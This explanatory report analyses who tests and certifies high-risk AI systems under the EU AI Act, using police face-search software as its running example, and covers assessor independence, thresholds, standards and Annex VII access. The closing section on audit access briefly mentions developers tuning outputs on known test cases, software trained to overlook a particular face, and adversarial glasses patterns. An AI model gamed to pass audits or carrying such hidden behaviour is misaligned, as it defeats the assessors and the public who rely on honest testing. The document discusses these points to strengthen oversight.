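The exception for police customers is tied to Annex VII, so it appears not to apply to a wireless face scanner that follows the procedure for radio equipment instead. A commercial body, rather than the public assessor, would then carry out any outside assessment, even if only police officers will use the device. The legislators probably did not intend this.

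For EU bodies, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the notified body for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, reports that he has set up a separate unit for the AI Act, staffed partly from other units and partly by new recruits. A voluntary survey of EU institutions and agencies found the most high-risk uses in employment and in freedom, security and justice, an area that includes policing and borders. His office has made study visits to Frontex and Europol to prepare. It is also the data protection authority and market surveillance authority for EU bodies, which raises a question about its independence.

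### The AI Office and the police exception

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. The Omnibus gave it exclusive supervision of AI systems built on such a model if the same company or corporate group developed both. Under the new Article 75(1e), it is also responsible for the outside assessment of these systems where Article 43 requires one. The Commission must entrust these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and lose the task immediately if it finds their work inadequate. The provider pays the notified body directly.

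Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model that handles text and images, uses it to build a video-search tool that identifies people, and sells the tool to police forces. Article 43(1) assigns the assessment to the data protection authority or its equivalent, but Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible and involves a notified body. The face-search company in the running example would probably avoid this conflict, because a model trained only to compare faces is not general-purpose. But developers increasingly build specialised products on general-purpose models, so the conflict could become more common.

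Article 75(1) exempts systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions. The provider of a tool that the police buy is normally the vendor, so the exemption does not clearly cover such a tool. The exemption also applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which deals only with financial institutions. If that condition applied to everyone on the list, the exemption would be useless to the police, so the exemption makes sense only if the condition applies to financial institutions alone.

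There are good arguments for putting the AI Office in charge. Its competence is exclusive, and the rule that grants it is newer than Article 43(1). In recital 31, the European Parliament and Council exclude systems that EU institutions provide or use, so they could also have excluded systems used by national police, border or asylum authorities if they had wanted to. (The exclusion also means that the EDPS should keep its role for Europol and Frontex.) Article 75(1c) requires national authorities to assist the AI Office when its investigations involve a public authority's data or AI system, which suggests that the legislators expected the Office to deal with such systems.

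The arguments for the national authority are at least as strong. The legislators rewrote the third paragraph of Article 43 but did not change the police exception in the first. Under Recital 31, national authorities should remain responsible where there is specific sectoral supervision, and policing is an obvious example. On a literal reading, the exemption would almost never apply, since a police force would need it only if it had trained its own general-purpose model.

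The most workable solution is for the AI Office to take responsibility and entrust the assessment to the authority that Article 43(1) names. One obstacle is that Article 75(1e) requires notified bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation", and nobody has designated the authority in the usual way. But Wiewiórowski says the AI Act itself appointed the EDPS to the role, and the same reasoning would apply to a national authority, whose role comes from the same sentence of Article 43(1). Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a provider in this position should get written agreement from both the AI Office and the authority before paying for an assessment.

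The AI Office has a role in assessment only when a system needs an outside assessor, but it can supervise systems whether or not they need one. It could therefore supervise the vendor of a re-offending score built on the vendor's own general-purpose model. The police force that uses the score would remain under national supervision, because the AI Office can supervise deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group.

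### Laboratories and advisers

Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more Union AI testing support structures. These structures test systems at the request of market surveillance authorities or the Commission, develop test methods and give independent scientific advice, but they cannot issue certificates. The article sets no deadline for designating them, so an authority preparing for December 2027 should ask the Commission whether a structure with biometric expertise is available, and find another laboratory if not.

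Recital 145, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31*, mentions two other sources of support for providers and notified bodies: the AI-on-demand platform (an online collection of European AI tools and research) and the European Digital Innovation Hubs (regional centres that help smaller organisations adopt digital technology). Both can help a small vendor prepare for assessment, but neither can approve a system.

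The EU also co-funds testing and experimentation facilities, where companies can try out AI products under realistic conditions. Four started in 2023, for manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and smart cities. None specialises in policing, borders or asylum. The smart-city facility comes closest, but it is a site for testing products such as traffic sensors and may not be equipped to measure how often facial recognition software picks the wrong person from a database of a million faces.

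National metrology institutes, the public bodies that maintain measurement standards, are a more natural choice for that work. France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais already evaluates AI systems. Universities with biometrics groups can help, especially with new test methods and with attacks that a commercial laboratory may not have seen. An institute or university can test under contract and could apply to become a notified body, but until then its report is only evidence for someone else's decision. A police force should also check the scope of any laboratory's accreditation, because accreditation for testing radio emissions does not show that a laboratory can test face recognition.

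If a purchase contract requires an independent test of a re-offending score or a visa-risk tool, a commercial certification company can also do it, but it will issue a private test report, not a certificate under Annex VII.

| Who | Legal basis | May test? | May certify under Annex VII? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Annex VI | Yes, its own system | No, but it signs the declaration of conformity |
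| Commercial notified body | Articles 29 to 33 | Yes, or through a subcontractor | Yes, within its codes, but not for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU bodies |
| Market surveillance authority | Articles 43(1) and 74(8) | Yes | Yes, for police, immigration and asylum authorities |
| EDPS | Articles 43(1) and 74(9) | Yes | Yes, for EU bodies |
| AI Office | Article 75(1e) | Through notified bodies | Through notified bodies; disputed for systems sold to the police |
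| Union AI testing support structure | Article 84 | Yes, at the request of authorities | No |
| Private laboratory, EU-funded test facility, metrology institute or university | Contract | Yes | No, unless it becomes a notified body |
| AI-on-demand platform and Digital Innovation Hubs | Recital 145 | Advice and technical support only | No |

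## What keeps the tester independent

A well-qualified assessor can still have reasons to pass a bad system. The company that built the system may be paying the assessor, or may have bought advice from the same firm a year earlier. A public authority that certified the system may later have to decide whether its own certificate was a mistake. Whoever tests a police system may need photographs, logs and access that only the police can provide. The Act's rule on advice is the clearest, while its rules on payment, authorities reviewing their own certificates, and dependence on the police leave large gaps.

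### Payment by the assessed company

Under Article 31(4), a notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. It must also document how it protects its impartiality. But a provider with private customers chooses its notified body and may pay the fee. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private bodies hired by the companies they assess. Decision 768/2008/EC, the template for EU product laws, forbids linking assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments. Article 31 has no such rule, although the impartiality clauses in ISO/IEC 17065 may partly fill the gap for accredited bodies.

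Article 45(2) requires a notified body that refuses or withdraws a certificate to inform all the others, which makes it harder for a vendor to try another body after a failure. It does not stop a vendor from looking for the most lenient body from the start.

Vendors to the police cannot choose their tester in this way, but they can when the test is voluntary, as with voluntary tests of re-offending scores and visa-risk tools. For those tests, the police force should choose and pay the laboratory itself.

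### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The written safeguards looked strict: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

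Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
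- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of readings were above the limit, while repeat measurements found 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

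The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors alone cannot explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one.

Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1%. Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the regulator enforced the limits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times above the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear a penalty. If a supervisor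 never acts on bad test results for a face-search system, vendors will probably take little notice of them.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part. They warn that over a longer period the checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

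The method should work well for error rates, because a second laboratory can run the same face-search test on the same photographs. It works less well for requirements such as human oversight. Gujarat's limits were numbers, so a false report was easy to prove, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether an officer has enough time to question a match.

### The PIP breast implants

Around 2000, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began filling some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* how PIP kept the industrial gel out of its books and forged invoices for medical gel. By the time investigators discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

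PIP contracted TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected the business records or had the implants examined.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, usually called *Schmitt*, held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to act with due diligence, and they had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that the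 law aimed to protect patients, and it left the conditions for liability to national law.

French courts have been harder on the certifier. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) reports that the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, found fault with the failure to review PIP's raw-material records. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the same court held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up on warning signs. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the criminal courts recognised the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as a victim of the fraud. These findings are compatible because a careless certifier is easier to deceive.

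It is unclear whether the records would have exposed PIP's fraud. The French court thought that PIP's purchases of approved gel clearly did not match the number of implants it sold, but Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that the forged invoices made the purchases look normal. PIP would have had more trouble hiding the fraud from an assessor who tested a few implants in a laboratory or called the gel supplier. The case does not prove that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP because of its fee. It does show, more worryingly, that an assessor could do very little for ten years without clearly breaking the rules.

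An assessor who reads the face-search company's test report and never runs the software is in a similar position. Annex VII requires the assessor to carry out its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. It also requires periodic audits, but they need not be unannounced. The EU regulation on medical devices, adopted after the PIP case, requires an unannounced audit at least every five years. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the German assessors' trade association, complains that a planned reform would largely abolish such audits. The association's members earn money from audits, but the PIP case supports their complaint.

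### Assessors who also sell advice

A firm that helped a company write its technical file would be checking its own work if it then assessed the file. Article 31(5) therefore bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It also bars them from any activity, particularly consultancy, that might compromise their judgement in the assessments they perform.

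The ban does not expressly cover a sister company in the same corporate group. One subsidiary could prepare the face-search company for its assessment while another carries it out, and the group would profit from both. Article 31 also sets no waiting period before a consultant can become an assessor. The general duty of impartiality may cover the worst cases, but a buyer should ask the notified body for a list of everything its group has sold to the vendor in recent years.

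Under Article 70, national authorities can also advise companies, especially small ones, on how to comply. They run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under official supervision. An authority could therefore help a start-up design its safeguards, certify the product and later supervise it. The authority earns no consultancy fee, but staff who suggested a safeguard may find it hard to admit that it does not work.

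### The authority that reviews its own certificate

The authority that certifies a face-search system sold to the police also supervises the system afterwards. It doesn't profit from issuing a certificate or risk losing a client by refusing one. But if the system starts to pick out the wrong people, the authority has to ask whether it should have refused the certificate, and admitting a mistake may embarrass it.

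Private assessors also face this temptation when they have to suspend or withdraw a certificate they issued, but a separate market surveillance authority watches the same products. The French authority, not TÜV Rheinland, established that PIP was using industrial silicone. Police systems lack this routine check by a separate authority. One safeguard also becomes circular, because Article 45(1) requires a notified body to report any questions from the market surveillance authority, which here would be itself.

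The urgent procedure in Article 46 can add a third decision. To authorise a system early, an authority must find that the system meets the requirements, so it has already taken a position on compliance when it later assesses the same system as notified body.

The Act guards against a similar conflict of interest in notifying authorities, whose staff may not both assess an applicant and decide on its designation (Article 28(4)). It has no matching rule for a market surveillance authority that acts as a notified body. Article 70 requires that authority to be impartial but allows one authority to combine several tasks. Articles 36 and 37 let the notifying authority and the Commission investigate notified bodies, but the ultimate sanction is to withdraw the designation, which a market surveillance authority does not need to act as a notified body.

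The roles are even more concentrated at EU level. Under Article 3(48) in Osborne Clarke's merged text, references to national competent authorities mean the European Data Protection Supervisor when EU bodies use the AI. Those authorities include notifying authorities, so a literal reading would make the Supervisor responsible for monitoring itself as a notified body.

The advantages of the double role are a weak argument for letting the same people make both decisions. Staff who examined the technical file already know its weak points, and fewer people see confidential police material, but an authority can keep most of these benefits if one team hands its file to another.

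### Dependence on the police

Article 31(4) requires the tester to be independent of operators with an "economic interest" in the system, but a police force that merely uses the system may not fit that description. The force may still badly want the system to pass. It also holds the best test material: stills from real investigations, the custody database and logs showing which matches officers accepted. This material is legally valuable to the vendor because, under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data that reflect its intended setting is presumed to meet the corresponding data requirement in Article 10(4).

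A police force could give the tester only its clearest stills, and the tester might never know. The force may also be less helpful next time if a laboratory reports poor results. Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with the competent authorities, but a private laboratory is not one of them. The duties to report problems and share records also exclude sensitive operational data. A data protection authority is in a stronger position because it has separate powers over police databases.

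The tester can depend less on the force by drawing cases at random from the force's logs, on a date the force does not choose. Environmental auditors in Gujarat announced their visits, so plants could run their filters properly for the day. If the force withholds a case, the test report should record that and give the reason. If the photographs cannot leave the building, the tester's own staff should run the software there.

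### Public or private testers

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argues for outside testers. The paper is about general-purpose models, but much of its argument applies to police systems. Companies that test themselves have a financial reason to choose lenient methods, and AI testing leaves a lot of room for choice. The paper proposes requiring an outside assessment unless a company has searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It argues that steady demand would attract new testing firms, lower prices and widen the range of expertise.

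Soder and Oueslati's warning examples include Enron and Wirecard. Both companies paid outside auditors, who failed to stop the fraud. Soder and Oueslati partly address this problem by calling for accreditation, active oversight and more testing capacity within governments.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine audit regimes from other industries. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of a company's management and tests that need only the model's outputs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022), which surveys audits in fields such as finance and health, concludes more generally that audits achieve little accountability unless the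 institutions around them are well designed.

The need for secrecy is a reason to have a public body test police systems, but the shortage of specialists is a reason to use private laboratories. Many private auditors in Gujarat became far more honest once their clients stopped choosing and paying them, which weakens the case for excluding private firms. A laboratory that the vendor neither chooses nor pays should take the measurements, and the public authority should decide on the certificate.

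### Remedies and their costs

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has yet tried these remedies on police AI.

| Remedy | Likely cost | Threats it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for certification and supervision | Low for a large authority, high for a small one | Self-review | Both teams answer to the same head |
| Review by another country's authority | High: translation, delay and security clearance | Self-review and dependence on the local police | Authorities may go easy on each other |
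| Random assignment with a fixed fee | Moderate: someone must run the pool and set fair fees | Payment by the company, and advice sold to win its business | Needs several qualified assessors |
| Repeat tests by a second laboratory | Moderate if limited to a random sample | Payment and self-review; also dependence on the police if the laboratory selects its own data | Covers only what a laboratory can measure |

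Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. These figures are a poor guide to the price of testing face recognition, but the design suggests that checking a fifth of the work can be enough to change behaviour.

Assigning commercial notified bodies at random would require a change to Article 43(1), but a public authority can already draw its laboratory at random. If Article 33 binds the authority, the vendor could veto the laboratory drawn. To avoid a veto, the authority could ask the vendor to accept the whole pool of laboratories before the draw.

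Review by another country's authority is probably too slow for every certificate, but it suits cases where a certified system has caused serious harm and the national authority would otherwise have to judge its own decision. For routine work, separate teams and a random sample of repeat tests by a second laboratory offer the best value. The second laboratory should send its results to both teams at the same time, so that the team that issued the certificate cannot withhold a bad result.

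## What the system is tested against

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no figure for it, so anyone testing the face-search system must get a pass mark from elsewhere. Under Article 9(8), the provider must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose before the test. It must then declare the accuracy levels and the metrics in the instructions for use.

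The order matters because a company that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. An assessor should ask for the test plan and check that it was written before the first results. The assessor should also check how the company obtained its declared figure. A company might truthfully declare that its software finds 99% of the people it searches for, but if it tested only on passport photographs, a police force can learn little from that figure about how the software performs on blurred stills.

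### From a purpose to a pass mark

Suppose the company sells its system only for finding leads by comparing stills from shop cameras with a custody database of a million people. The most serious foreseeable harm is that police question or arrest someone who was never in the shop. The metric most closely related to that harm is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a match when the person searched for is not in the database.

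To set a threshold for the metric, the company needs to know how the force will use the system. Suppose the force runs 8,000 searches a year, and in 5,000 of them the person is not in the database. With a false positive rate of 1%, the software returns false matches in 50 of those searches. If the officers who check the results accept one false match in ten, about five innocent people come under suspicion each year. If five is the most that the company can defend, its threshold is 1%.

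A test on a sample can only estimate the true rate, which is why the Act calls the thresholds probabilistic. The company should therefore also say how certain the result must be. To be 95% confident that the true rate of false matches is below 1%, it needs about 300 searches with no false matches, or more if any occur.

The company also needs a limit on missed matches, since software that hardly ever returns a name will pass any test for false matches. It should set separate limits for different groups of people, because the overall error rate can be 1% while the rate for one ethnic group is 3%.

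| Step | In the example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Finding leads from shop-camera stills | The company, in its instructions and sales material |
| Harm | Police suspect an innocent person | The company, in its risk management; the force makes its own impact assessment |
| Metric | False positive identification rate, overall and by group | The company, unless it follows a standard that specifies one |
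| Threshold | Below 1%, with 95% confidence | The company; an outside assessor can reject it |
| Test conditions | Real shop-camera quality, a database of a million, a realistic mix of people | The company; an outside assessor can demand more tests |

The company makes the first decision at every step. For a re-offending score, which goes through internal control, it also makes the last decision before the sale. Choosing to accept five wrongly suspected people a year, rather than one or twenty, is not a technical matter, and the people who might be wrongly suspected have no say in it. Harmonised standards are meant to leave fewer of these decisions to the company.

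### The European standards in late 2026

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the Act. It sends each draft, marked "prEN", to the national standards bodies for comments and a vote, a stage called the enquiry. Normally a formal vote on the final text follows, and then publication as an "EN". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the published standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

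So far one standard, EN 18286, has been cited. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists all the others as drafts in July, and the European Parliament's timeline showed no further publication by October.

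| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Robustness | No separate draft listed | None |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Draft |
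| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The only finished standard, EN 18286, does little to settle which thresholds a system must meet. It covers quality management, so it can make a company follow an orderly procedure for choosing thresholds, but the company still chooses them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) also notes that the standard is not specific to any sector.

No title on Portail Qualité's list mentions biometrics, policing, migration or borders, though the list names only 17 of the committee's 35 drafts. prEN 18281 should be relevant to face search, which is a form of computer vision, but a standard for computer vision in general is unlikely to set a false match rate for police searches. Makers of re-offending scores have even less guidance, because the only European accuracy draft on the list is about images. ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard in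 development, covers measuring the performance of classification and similar tasks, which would include many risk scores.

An international standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it. A vendor's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, therefore does not establish that presumption on its own.

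Under the new Article 42(3), a system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That law's main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after those for security systems under the AI Act. This route covers attacks on the face-search software, but not whether the software picks the wrong person.

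### Will the rest arrive in time?

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, and any draft that has not reached its enquiry by December 2026 would be cited after the high-risk duties start. A lack of standards will not automatically delay those duties again. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the start date to the availability of standards or other support, but Parliament and Council chose fixed dates.

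To speed up standards development, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. EN 18286 still had a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group is also to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

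Skipping the vote matters most for a subject like bias. If an expert objects during the enquiry that a proposed metric hides errors affecting a small minority, the objection may not be addressed until the second edition, while vendors already benefit from the presumption of conformity under the first.

### Common specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission may do this only if the Official Journal does not already cite a standard covering the same requirements and is not likely to cite one within a reasonable period.

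A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same points, it must repeal the specifications for them.

None seem to exist yet for high-risk systems. In recital 40 of the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council list them among the support tools that were late and tell the Commission to have such measures ready in time.

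Biometric identification would be a sensible place to start. The field is narrow, its error measures are well established, and a specification could set limits that a general standard on computer vision will probably leave open. Vendors who apply the specification in full could also be exempt from compulsory outside assessment, so the Commission would need to be confident that the limits were strict enough to replace an assessor's judgement.

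### Should standards bodies decide questions of rights?

Although CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, the Commission asked them for standards that help minimise risks to fundamental rights as well as safety. The European Ombudsman notes this request in the background to an inquiry into the process, which began with a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

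The complaint relies on two rulings of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting of standards must be open too. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. It also says a few large companies dominate the drafting.

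In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepts that it must monitor the standards work closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve smaller companies and civil society. After a standard is cited, Parliament or a member state can file a formal objection, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law.

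That last point is the weak part of the reply. In the face-search example, the number of innocent people who come under suspicion depends directly on the false positive rate. If a standard set that rate, the Commission could treat the rate as technical content, even though it would also determine how much risk the public bears.

The complaint about secrecy is well founded. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether large companies dominate. Other interests do have some access. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

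The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, saying that the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. The decision concerns how the Commission handled the process and does not settle whether private experts should be making these choices at all.

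A good practical reason for having standards anyway is that, according to Recital 40, they reduce the risk of countries interpreting the Act differently. Without them, one laboratory might test the face-search software against 10,000 photographs and another against a million. A larger database gives the software more chances to find a lookalike, so the second laboratory would probably report a worse result for the same product. The product could then fail in one country and pass in another, and a police force could not compare two products from their declared figures.

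This argument supports common methods of measurement, which standards bodies are well equipped to write. It is a much weaker argument for letting those bodies decide how many false suspicions are tolerable. A public body accountable for the decision should set that limit. The Commission could do so for biometrics through common specifications, but Article 41 allows this only before the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements.

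### Testing without a standard

Until then, an assessor of a face-search system can borrow the methods of biometric testing. The ISO/IEC 19795 series is the usual reference:

- Part 1 defines the error rates and explains how to plan a test and report the results.
- Part 2 distinguishes tests on stored images from tests with volunteers in a simulated setting.
- Part 6 covers tests of a system in its real place of use.
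- Part 10 covers differences in performance between demographic groups.

These documents make results comparable and repeatable, but they contain no pass mark for police use and give no presumption of conformity with the Act. The threshold must still be based on the harm, as in the calculation above. The assessor should then compare it with what other products achieve, because Article 8 requires providers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competitors reach 0.3% under the same conditions, a provider will struggle to defend 1% as "appropriate".

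Comparing groups raises a legal problem because the tester may need to know the ethnic origin of the people in the photographs. Article 4a lets the company use such data to correct bias, but forbids it to let other parties see the data and requires it to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Annex VII, however, gives a notified body access to the test data. These rules are hard to reconcile, so the assessor should agree with the company beforehand how to check the group results, or build a separate test set on its own legal basis.

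The 19795 series has no counterpart for re-offending scores or visa-risk tools, so the assessor has to rely more on reasoning from harm.

The written record therefore matters more. Under Annex IV, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it meets the requirements and list any other standards it used. For each threshold, the file should also give the date, the person who approved it, the alternatives they rejected and the assumptions behind the number. In the example, the 1% limit assumes that officers wrongly accept only one false match in ten. If the force later finds from its logs that officers accept half, the company would need to lower the limit to 0.2% to keep the number of wrongly suspected people at five.

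Assessors can also help one another by publishing the metrics and thresholds they have accepted. A data protection authority that certifies police systems could do this without naming the vendor or revealing operational details. The next vendor would then know what to aim for, and the public could see how many mistakes the authority considers acceptable.

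## How the assessment is carried out, step by step

Under Annex VII, the face-search company has to pass an audit of how the company operates and an examination of the file on its product, with a separate application for each. Because the customer is a police force, both applications go to the market surveillance authority, which acts as the assessor. The annex, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, sets no deadline for the assessor's decisions, so a company that hopes to sell in December 2027 should ask early how long the authority expects to take.

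### The application and the audit

The first application covers the quality management system. The company submits its procedures, a list of all the AI systems it develops under them, the technical documentation for each system, and a description of how it keeps the procedures effective. It must also declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. For products with private customers, this requirement stops a vendor from applying to several bodies at once and using whichever approval comes first.

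The assessor then decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons. A good way to test the procedures is to pick one past software release and find out who approved the new training photographs, who ran the tests, and who decided that the results were good enough. If the procedures require a separate test for each ethnic group and nobody can find the results, the staff are probably ignoring the procedures.

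The Omnibus made this part easier for smaller companies. Those without partner or linked enterprises may meet some of the quality management rules in a simplified way. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may provide their technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Notified bodies must accept the form, but an assessor who finds the answers insufficient can still ask for more evidence.

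### The technical file

The second application concerns the product itself, and its file follows the list in Annex IV. For the face-search system, the file includes the software version and how it relates to earlier ones, where the training photographs came from, the main design choices, the test logs, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and any changes the company plans to make after the sale.

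The assessor should check these parts for contradictions, such as instructions stating that the system works well on shop-camera stills when the test data contain only passport photographs.

A company that licenses its matching software from a supplier may not have the training data or the model's parameters (the numbers the software learned in training). Article 25(4) requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The assessor should ask for the agreement at the start, because a supplier with no obligation to provide this information and access could halt the assessment months later.

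### How access widens

Points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII give the assessor more access as its doubts grow:

1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a secure remote connection.
3. It may require the company to supply more evidence or run more tests.
4. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
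5. If it has exhausted all other reasonable means and still cannot judge compliance, it may make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

Suppose the company reports a false positive identification rate of 0.4%, well below its limit of 1%. The assessor looks at the test data and finds that nearly all the photographs show men. It asks for a test on women, and the company reports one false match in 200 searches. This is weak evidence, because software with a true rate of 2% would produce one or no false matches in 200 searches about 9% of the time. The assessor therefore runs several thousand searches of its own and finds a rate of 2% for women. The assessor can then refuse the certificate without seeing the model's parameters.

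The assessor needs access to the model itself when testing its outputs cannot settle a question, for example when the assessor suspects that someone has trained the software to overlook a particular face. The condition for access is strict, so an assessor who may need the model should record each test and question, and explain why the result or answer left doubt.

Annex VII does not specify what happens if the company resists and the doubt remains. The better reading is that an unresolved doubt about an important requirement leads to refusal of the certificate, because the procedure is meant to demonstrate compliance. That would also give the company a reason to open the model voluntarily.

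### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the activity of parts of a neural network. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the whole model, including its parameters, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, source code, data and the developer's own test results. In these terms, an assessor under Annex VII starts with outside-the-box access, moves to black-box tests if they have doubts, and gets white-box access only as a last resort.

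Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss too much. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess where the failures are. They also cannot study components separately. For instance, if face-search software discards poor stills before comparing faces, an outsider who sees only the final list cannot tell whether the quality filter or the matching caused a miss. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

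White-box access allows stronger methods. A tester can calculate how each small change to an image would alter the match score, and use this to search for failures instead of relying on trial and error. For example, the tester might find a printed pattern on a pair of glasses that makes the software miss the wearer. The tester can also examine which internal features drive a result, or retrain the model to bring out abilities that do not appear in normal use.

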